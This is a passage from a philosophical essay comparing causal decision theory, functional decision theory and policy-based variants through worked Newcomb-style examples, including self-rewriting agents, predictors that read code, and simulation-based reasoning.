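Schwarz objects to advance binding by pointing to Newcomb's Revenge, where committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. A causal agent considering a general commitment can treat the vengeful demon's response as one more possible effect of committing. Suppose both the original demon and the vengeful one are always right and haven't examined her yet. If she has a 1% chance of meeting the original demon and a 0.1% chance of meeting the vengeful one, committing to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem raises her expected winnings from $1,011 to $10,001, so she should pay up to $8,990 to commit. If the probabilities were swapped, the same commitment would cost her $9,001 on average, and she should refuse it even if it were free.

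She cares how likely she is to meet the vengeful demon, not whether he is unfair. If Schwarz's reader is right that people often reward trustworthiness and that such demons are rare, she has a good reason to make herself trustworthy. She has less reason to commit to declining the Adversarial Offer, because refusing to buy boxes doesn't make anyone trust her. The value of that commitment depends on how many adversarial sellers she expects to meet and how many good offers she would have to refuse.

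### Rewriting oneself at seven in the morning

The buyer could make a more powerful general commitment than the contracts and rules considered so far by replacing her whole way of making decisions. In an example from Arbital, an agent starts as a causal decision theorist and, at 7am one day, gains the ability to rewrite her own decision procedure. The procedure she would install is called "son-of-CDT".

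A causal decision theorist who can rewrite herself chooses her new dispositions by their effects. If a predictor is going to scan her brain at 8am, what she installs at 7am will affect what he finds, so she wants her future self to take one box when she meets him. If another predictor scanned her at 6am, nothing she installs at 7am can affect his prediction, so she wants her future self to take both boxes when she meets him. She wants this even if he correctly foresaw at 6am how she would rewrite herself.

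The same cutoff applies to copies of herself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a prisoner's dilemma between identical deterministic agents, in which each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. They observe that if someone can change an agent's program after it has been copied, CDT recommends making it defect, since this adds 1 to its score whatever the copy does. An agent rewriting herself at 7am would therefore make herself cooperate with any copy made later and defect against any copy made earlier. The earlier copy can also rewrite itself at 7am and reasons the same way, so both defect and each scores 1. Two copies made at 8am would cooperate and each score 2.

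Son-of-CDT follows CDT for correlations that arose before 7am and something like FDT for those that arise afterwards. The agent doesn't need to foresee which problems she will face, because she can install a general instruction to consider how each correlation arose. This does a lot to repair the commitment defence, because she will decline the offer of a seller who examines her after 7am, even if she has never heard of him.

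### Two sellers

Suppose it is 7am and the buyer will receive two Adversarial Offers at noon. The early seller examined her at 6am and has already filled his boxes. The late seller will examine her and fill his boxes at 8am. Each seller predicts correctly three times in four and can foresee the effects of any rewriting. She can now choose a separate instruction for each seller. She is certain that the early seller predicted a purchase, and before considering her own choice, she thinks he was equally likely to have predicted either box.

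This constructed example uses Oesterheld and Conitzer's figures. The middle columns show what each instruction is worth to her at 7am, and the last column shows her average result with either seller.

| Instruction | Early seller, as valued at 7am | Late seller, as valued at 7am | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on following CDT | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy the left-hand box | +$0.50 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
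| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She installs an instruction to decline the late seller's boxes and buy the early seller's left-hand box. She expects to gain 50 cents in total with this instruction and to lose 50 cents without it, so she would pay up to $1 for the ability to rewrite herself. In fact, she loses nothing to the late seller but still loses an average of 25 cents to the early one, which is only 25 cents better than her average result without the instruction. If she pays 60 cents to rewrite herself, she ends up worse off on average than if she had done nothing.

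The example also shows that the usual summary of son-of-CDT, as CDT about older correlations, is slightly inaccurate. If she told her noon self to keep using CDT with the early seller, she would expect to lose 25 cents. She would therefore rather choose the box herself at 7am, just as the original buyer would rather choose on Monday. But the early seller is just as likely to have predicted her choice at 7am as her choice at noon.

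At noon she may not know when a seller examined her. Suppose she has to install one instruction for all sellers of unknown date, and thinks that a proportion e of them examined her before 7am. An instruction to buy the left-hand box then looks worth

$0.50 × e − $0.25 × (1 − e) = $0.75 × e − $0.25

per offer. This is positive if e is above 1/3. She will therefore install an instruction to buy from all of them if she thinks more than a third are early, and she will lose 25 cents on average every time.

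Arbital's contributors think this is a poor result for CDT. They say the causal theorist must recognise two subjects, rational choice and the complicated procedure that a rational agent would force on her future self, while a logical decision theorist (their broader term for followers of theories like FDT) needs only one. The early seller illustrates the objection, since he and the late seller offer the same boxes on the same terms and predict her equally well.

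A causal theorist can answer that 7am is not arbitrary, because it is when the agent first became able to influence later predictions by changing herself. She cannot influence the early seller's prediction this way. This answer is consistent, and it bears on the claim that the commitment defence concedes the case for FDT, because a causal decision theorist with unlimited power to rewrite herself would not install FDT. If both sellers predict her by modelling her reasoning, a functional decision theorist declines both offers, while son-of-CDT buys from the early seller. So even the most general commitment protects her average winnings only against predictors who examine her after she makes it.

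### Predictions older than the buyer

The natural response is to move the commitment earlier. If she had rewritten herself at 5am, the seller who scanned her at 6am would also have been a late seller. But Cooper and colleagues illustrate the limit of this response with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth. Committing to one-boxing at any later point in the agent's life would have no effect on the prediction, so CDT would always recommend committing to two-boxing, if to anything.

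They add that one could in principle evaluate her choice from a time before her birth, and imagine her intervening on her own genes. Even CDT might favour one-boxing from that standpoint. But she never occupies it, so she could never have made the commitment. A causal theorist who appeals to it is describing an ideal standpoint rather than an opportunity she missed, and would need a separate argument for why what CDT recommends from there should matter to her.

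Suppose, by contrast, that the seller in the Adversarial Offer reads the buyer's DNA at birth, fills two boxes accordingly and offers them to her thirty years later. Her whole life before the offer is then like the Monday after the original seller's prediction. If she can only stay free or bind herself to decline, CDT favours binding herself at any time between first understanding the offer and receiving it.

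If she can commit to anything she likes, however, CDT never favours declining. Whether she was ten or thirty, she would choose to bind herself to buying the better-looking box. Being able to rewrite herself would therefore leave her exposed to this seller for life, while a friend who would only hold her money would protect her completely.

### Agents whose code others can read

Few people are likely to meet a seller who has read their DNA, but others can often read a computer program's code from the beginning. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a program's programmers may understand it well enough to predict, say 90% of the time, whether it will cooperate with them. The program could then face a problem like Newcomb's even if no one can predict its choices perfectly.

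Access to code also makes commitment easier, because a program can bind itself by changing its own code. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that a program following CDT would overwrite its code in advance to avoid following CDT in Newcomb's problem, but would still take both boxes if it faced the problem before modifying itself. According to the blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, any sufficiently powerful intelligence built on CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using CDT, because problems like Newcomb's are the norm. If Arbital's account of son-of-CDT is right, such a program would stop using CDT only for correlations that arise after the rewrite.

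Casper also describes a repeated game much like the Adversarial Offer. Before each round, a predictor uses his model of a program to predict which of two boxes it will choose. He puts a $1 debt in that box and $3 in the other. A program following CDT always calculates an expected gain of at least $1 from playing, but loses $1 every time.

Even if the program could not anticipate the first round, it can anticipate the second. If it can rewrite itself between rounds, and the predictor updates his model to match, CDT will recommend installing code that refuses to play. But the predictor might keep using a copy of the program that he took at the start, and that copy might also predict the rewriting. In that case, nothing the program installs can affect what he puts in the boxes, so CDT will favour installing code that chooses a box, and the program will keep losing.

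The date of the copy would matter in the same way in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case. A researcher reads the code of a trading program and threatens to release a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He deploys the virus only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. Once he has deployed it, CDT recommends paying. If the program could rewrite itself before he read its code, it would make itself refuse, and he would leave it alone. If he had already copied the code and wasn't going to look again, a later rewrite wouldn't deter him, so CDT would recommend leaving the program ready to pay.

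A program has an advantage over the buyer facing the DNA-reading seller because a programmer chooses how it makes decisions. Soares and Fallenstein argue that we should not program an agent to follow CDT if it will play the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. A programmer can accept this advice on purely causal grounds, because she chooses before anyone has copied the program or read its code, and so can still influence every later prediction of what it will do.

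## Causal theories that choose whole plans

A programmer can build refusal into a program before anyone reads its code. Some theorists want a theory of rational choice that has the same effect for any agent. An agent who followed it would act as she would have committed herself to act, without paying for a commitment.

### Policy-CDT and the opt-out fee

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a repair of this kind, which they call policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the agent follows the policy that CDT would have had her commit to on Monday, even though she had no way to commit.

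In the opt-out case, the buyer has four policies: pay the 20-cent fee on Monday, or refuse it and then buy box 1, buy box 2 or buy nothing. The Monday values below are calculated with the contents of the boxes held fixed, on the assumption that she is certain the seller predicted a purchase and thinks he was equally likely to have predicted either box.

| Policy | Value on Monday | Average result |
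|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse the fee, buy box 1 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse the fee, buy box 2 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse the fee, buy nothing | $0 | $0 |

Refusing the fee and buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying, whatever the boxes contain. Policy-CDT therefore never recommends paying, and the Dutch book fails.

Policy-CDT makes the buyer's preferences on Monday and Tuesday agree, but on both days she ranks buying a box first, because the money is already in place on Monday. She therefore refuses the fee, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, whereas an orthodox causal decision theorist pays the fee and loses only 20 cents.

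Choosing a whole policy doesn't help when the Adversarial Offer is the agent's only decision, because the policy is then just an act. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the agent still loses money on average.

Under policy-CDT, the buyer also no longer has a reason to commit on Monday. She values the purchase at 50 cents or more, so she would turn down a free device that bound her to decline, whereas an orthodox buyer would accept it.

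### The peppermint and the wife

Oesterheld and Conitzer think this approach is promising but hard to specify. On one reading, the agent follows the policy that CDT would have wanted to commit to just before the first decision of the scenario. They object to this reading with a variant of Newcomb's problem. On Thursday, the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she chooses whether to take one box or two. The prediction depends only on Friday's scan, and on Thursday she may think it very unlikely that she will face either the scan or the choice of boxes.

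On this reading, policy-CDT recommends taking one box on Saturday, because a commitment made on Thursday would have influenced the scan. If nobody had offered her the peppermint, Saturday's decision would have been her first, and policy-CDT would have recommended taking both.

Taking one box was the better policy however unlikely the problem seemed on Thursday. If she gave it a chance of one in a thousand, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of taking one box was worth $990 and taking both was worth $11. A commitment that cost money might not have been worth buying at such odds, but under policy-CDT, following the better policy is free.

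Likewise, if someone offered the buyer in the Adversarial Offer a peppermint on Saturday, before the seller's prediction, policy-CDT would recommend declining the boxes on Tuesday. Being offered the peppermint would save her 25 cents on average, whether or not she ate it.

A defender could avoid this by starting from an earlier moment, such as the first decision of the agent's life. Trivial choices would then make no difference, since any adult has made thousands of them. But the agent would now take one box whenever the predictor examined her as an adult, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced policy-CDT to repair the theory while keeping its advice to take both boxes.

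Their second objection concerns the earlier case of the couple with a shared bank account, in which the wife decides whether to opt out and, under standard CDT, pays the fee. She and her husband have the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear how policy-CDT should apply here.

If a policy covers only one person's decisions, the husband's policy covers only his decision on Tuesday, and he will buy. His wife can only predict this, so she pays the fee. One person making both decisions would have refused it, even with the same money, beliefs and theory. If a policy covers both spouses, they refuse the fee, but the theory then needs a rule for whose decisions to group together. Meacham sketches an extreme answer, in which each agent does her part in the best plan covering every possible agent, judged by one objective set of starting probabilities.

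The peppermint case shows that policy-CDT violates a condition Edward McClennen calls separability. Under this condition, what an agent should do at some point in a series of decisions depends on what she faces from then on, and not on which decisions she faced earlier or might have faced instead. Orthodox CDT satisfies it, since on Tuesday the buyer treats the boxes the same way whether or not the seller offered her an opt-out on Monday.

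McClennen's resolute agent also violates separability, because she lets an earlier plan guide her, so a defender of resolve will not consider a violation a fault in itself. But the peppermint case is harder to defend, because on Thursday the agent formed no plan about Newcomb's problem and may not have known she would face it.

A buyer can refuse the opt-out fee without any violation. If she follows policy-CDT, she does on Tuesday what she would have done if the offer had been her only decision. The repair changes only the value she assigns on Monday to Tuesday's purchase.

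### Valuing later acts like present ones

Rothfus makes the same change in his plan-based version of CDT, which he proposed in response to Spencer's two-room case. With Spencer's less reliable predictor, an orthodox causal theorist expects an average of $26 from Room 2 and takes the $35 in Room 1.

Suppose she instead values taking a box later as she would value taking it now. She thinks each box has a 40% chance of holding the whole $100 and a 20% chance of holding half, so a plan to enter Room 2 and take box A is worth

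0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $50.

She enters Room 2 and so respects Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, under which she should not accept a forced $35 when another option guarantees $40. But by her own earlier forecast, she will leave with $26 on average, $9 less than she would have received in Room 1.

Rothfus reports that valuing present and future acts symmetrically, as he proposes, is not enough to make causal theorists satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in every problem. A variant of Spencer's case, which is not Rothfus's, suggests how this could happen. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes only after the agent enters Room 2. Before she enters, her best plan is to take the $40 envelope, since the predictor would foresee a plan to take a box. But once he has filled the boxes, one of them will look worth at least $50 to her, so she would not carry out the envelope plan. If she considers only plans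 that she would carry out, she rejects it and takes the $35 again.

In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer has no later act to evaluate, so plan-based CDT still recommends buying. In the opt-out case, symmetrical valuation gives the figures in the Monday column above, so she declines to pay the fee and buys.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, develop a more general theory of planning. Their agent acts and observes by turns, in a world with a hidden state that may influence both what she does and what she sees. In the Adversarial Offer, the hidden state would be the contents of the boxes. She values an act by the utility of what she will observe next plus the value of carrying on from there. In the causal version, the probability of the next observation e is

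the sum, over hidden states s, of P(s, given her history so far) × P(e, given s, her history and her act).

The first term doesn't include the act she is considering, so that act gives her no evidence about the hidden state.

Everitt and colleagues then ask whether it would help to choose a whole policy instead of the next act. Evidential decision theory splits into two theories here, because learning one's whole future policy may be better evidence about the hidden state than learning one's next act. They prove that causal decision theory remains a single theory, because fixing every future act by intervention gives the same probability for the next observation as fixing only the next act.

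Commitment therefore remains a separate act in their theory. In one example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. With the contract in force, taking one box leaves her $1,000 better off than taking both, whatever the prediction was. The sequential causal agent signs only if the predictor hasn't made his prediction yet. Evidential agents don't need the contract, because they take one box anyway.

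If the buyer pays for the box and sees what is in it in the same step, the theory recommends buying. On Monday it also recommends refusing the opt-out fee, because it doesn't count Tuesday's purchase as evidence about the boxes. But Everitt and colleagues do count past acts as evidence. If she pays in one step and opens the box in the next, her payment is a past act by the time she opens it. The formula then values the purchase at −$0.25, so she declines. Adding an uneventful pause before she opens the box reverses the recommendation, much as the peppermint did.

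### Policies older than the prediction

To make the buyer decline without relying on such a pause, a theory of this kind has to evaluate her policy from a point before the seller examined her. Meacham's rule of doing what one would have wanted to bind oneself to do, which keeps Eve in Eden, is one such theory. The agent compares comprehensive strategies, which cover every decision problem. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy S is

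the sum, over possible worlds w, of ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where ic stands for her initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. She finds the strategy with the highest total and does what it specifies for her present problem. She doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier plan.

The colon in ic(w : S) can be read evidentially or causally. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w given that she follows S. A strategy of buying is then worth −$0.25 per offer and a strategy of declining $0, so she declines. In the causal version, she considers what following S would bring about. She declines if her strategy could influence the prediction, but she buys if the seller made the prediction before she was born.

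Meacham considers several readings of "initial credences". They might be the first credences the agent ever had, although he finds this choice arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have with no evidence. He also mentions the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

Following Greene, Barnett objects in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that this discards the wrong thing. In Newcomb's problem, someone who favours one box reasons about causes from an earlier time and need not forget what she knows. The buyer's case supports the objection, because she has learned nothing about what is in the boxes and so has no evidence to set aside. The causal version's verdict depends on when the seller examined her.

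Meacham admits that his rules have counterintuitive results. They require an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar to go there even if she expects to start drinking, because going and staying sober is the best strategy. They would similarly require a buyer who expected to give in on Tuesday to refuse Monday's opt-out. A real commitment would protect someone who follows her theory imperfectly, but a rule to act as if she had committed would not.

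Oesterheld and Conitzer compare policy-CDT to Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. Under a theory that ranks dispositions to choose by their effects, the buyer should decline if those effects include the effect on the seller's prediction. The ranking is still causal, but it does not depend only on the effects of Tuesday's act. Like policy-CDT, such a theory requires a date from which to start counting effects.

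Barnett offers an explicit date. Barnett's policy-based CDT uses the same causal graphs as ordinary CDT but adds a node for the agent's policy, which influences both her act and any prediction of it. To evaluate an act a, she imagines an intervention on her policy instead of on the act, and works out

the sum, over outcomes o, of U(o) × P(o, if her policy were to do a in this problem).

Barnett does not apply this to the Adversarial Offer. But if the seller bases his prediction on the buyer's policy, a policy of buying leads him to leave the chosen box empty three times in four, so she declines. She does not need to make an earlier decision, and a peppermint would make no difference.

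The policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. The early universe doesn't qualify, because it might determine the agent's policy without implementing it, and neither does the researcher who wrote the agent's code. DNA presumably doesn't qualify either, so the agent would buy from a seller who had read her DNA at birth.

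Under this rule, whether agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin depends on physical history. In one version, a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing is the common source of both agents' behaviour, so each agent can treat her policy as influencing the other, and they cooperate. In a second version, the professor only asks each student to build an agent with their favourite decision theory, and the students happen to write the same algorithm. Each agent's policy begins with her own student's design and has no influence on the other agent, so they defect. A functional decision theorist would cooperate in both versions.

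Barnett also disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein about the blackmailer who already has a copy of a causal agent's code. They think the agent would leave herself ready to pay, even if she could choose the policy she had always had. On Barnett's account, her policy is the original code from which the blackmailer made his copy, so she refuses to pay and the blackmailer leaves her alone.

The theory has to settle which earlier acts belong to a policy. Barnett discusses a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If she registered an interest last year, she gets a $100 discount, but she cannot remember whether she did. With a probability p that she registered, joining is worth

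$100 × p − $50,

so she should join only if p is at least 1/2. A rule of acting as she would have committed to act seems to tell her to join whatever p is, since registering and joining was the best plan. Barnett avoids this by letting the policy cover only the present decision. If the agent is unsure what she did last year, her policy today does not control it.

Barnett finds it harder to say what counts as part of the policy in the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion that influences whether an agent smokes were part of her policy, the theory would treat it as something she controls and imply that she shouldn't smoke. Barnett thinks the lesion only influences the policy, but concedes that the general line between a policy and its influences looks "worryingly arbitrary".

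The agent must also ignore what she has learned since her policy took shape. Barnett considers a benefactor who tosses a coin and asks for $5 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he pays $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid the $5. She has seen the coin land tails, but policy-based CDT still values paying at

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50

and tells her to hand over the money. Barnett accepts this result while admitting to having no compelling argument for it in this particular case.

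Barnett's theory is causal about the consequences of a policy but not about what an agent controls when she acts. Every arrow in Barnett's graphs represents a causal influence. But on Tuesday the buyer cannot alter the neurons that the seller examined on Sunday, so CDT as usually defined would hold them fixed. Barnett answers that choosing an act also means choosing to have been the kind of agent who performs it. James Joyce, whose view Barnett rejects, holds that a causal agent can wish she had that kind of agent's options without having them.

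| Theory | What it evaluates | From when | Adversarial Offer | Causal in the usual sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-CDT | Policies for the whole scenario | Just before the first decision | Buy | Not if a prediction falls between decisions |
| Rothfus's plan-based CDT | Plans | The present | Buy | Yes |
| Sequential CDT of Everitt and colleagues | The next act and what follows | The present | Buy, if she sees the contents at once | Only if she sees the contents at once |
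| Meacham's cohesive theory, evidential version | Strategies for every problem | Her initial credences | Decline | No |
| Meacham's cohesive theory, causal version | Strategies for every problem | Her initial credences | Decline, if her strategy influenced the seller | No |
| Barnett's policy-based CDT | Policies for the present problem | The policy's first physical form | Decline, if her policy influenced the seller | No |

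### Preparing for the worse box

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, which requires neither a commitment nor an earlier standpoint. The buyer might have more than one set of probabilities for the contents of the boxes, with box 1 probably empty on one set and box 2 probably empty on another. She could then judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worse. If that set gives the box a 75% chance of being empty, buying it has an expected value of −$0.25, so she declines. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on any set of probabilities.

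This comes closer than the policy theories to what an orthodox causal theorist wants. But the same pessimism could make the buyer decline good offers, such as those from the generous seller who fills the box he expects her to buy. On the same two sets of probabilities, the lowest expected value of each of his boxes is also −$0.25, so she would decline and miss an average gain of $1.25.

### The buyer who might be a simulation

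Cooper and colleagues leave the causal rule alone and change the agent's beliefs about who she is. Perhaps Newcomb's predictor works by simulating her, and she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes him to put in the million. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. With equal credence in each, and assuming that the simulation cares about the real agent's winnings, taking one box is worth

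0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. An ordinary causal decision theorist would then take one box without any commitment.

Philosophers would disagree about how likely she is to be the simulation if the predictor were less accurate. Suppose he tosses a coin, simulates her on tails and fills the opaque box at random on heads, which makes him right 75% of the time. Some would say the probability is 1/4, because she exists however the coin lands and has learned nothing about it. Others would count the expected copies of her and say 1/3. Taking one box is better by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second.

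Cooper and colleagues generalise the second view to many other problems, including some in which nobody runs a literal simulation. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy ex ante is among those CDT permits. The prediction must depend continuously on the agent's policy, so that a tiny change in how she randomises cannot make it jump. If the predictor samples her choice more than once, the samples must also be independent. Without continuity, they prove that no theory of how likely the agent is to be a copy always works if it meets two modest requirements. It must give her some chance of being any exact copy of her that might exist, and no chance of being in a situation that could not arise.

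Even when the conditions hold, CDT may also permit bad policies. In one example, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, it permits both the best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, and the worst, cooperating about 36% of the time.

Their version of CDT requires a ratifiable policy, one that still looks best to an agent who expects to follow it. They say that this version works poorly when the agent cannot randomise, and the Adversarial Offer rules out randomising in a way the seller cannot predict. In a simple version of the offer, the seller runs one perfect simulation of the buyer, who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real buyer. If she expects to decline and is the real buyer, both boxes are full and she would gain $2 by buying one. If she is the simulation, buying would change only the contents of boxes that the real buyer will not buy. Buying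 therefore looks better to her, so declining is not ratifiable.

Buying box 1 is not ratifiable either. If she is real, the money is in box 2. If she is the simulation, choosing something else would put $3 in box 1, which the real buyer is about to buy.

The method works in Newcomb's problem because the real agent takes the opaque box either way, so the simulation can help her by filling it. In an adversarial offer, the simulation would have to stop the real buyer from buying, which it cannot do. Functional decision theory recommends declining because the agent imagines the prediction and the purchase changing together. Cooper and colleagues point out that, in their approach, an agent can influence either the prediction or the purchase, but not both.

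If the buyer can randomise, and the simulation randomises independently, choosing each of the three options a third of the time is a ratifiable policy. As the real buyer, she would gain $1 on average from either box and nothing from declining. As the simulation, she would leave the real buyer with an average of 33 cents by choosing a box and $1.33 by declining. If she gives equal weight to being the real buyer and being the simulation, the three options have the same expected value, so she has no reason to depart from the policy, which earns her 67 cents on average. But if the seller also copies the state of her randomising device, the simulation always makes the same choice as she does, and she loses a dollar every time she buys.
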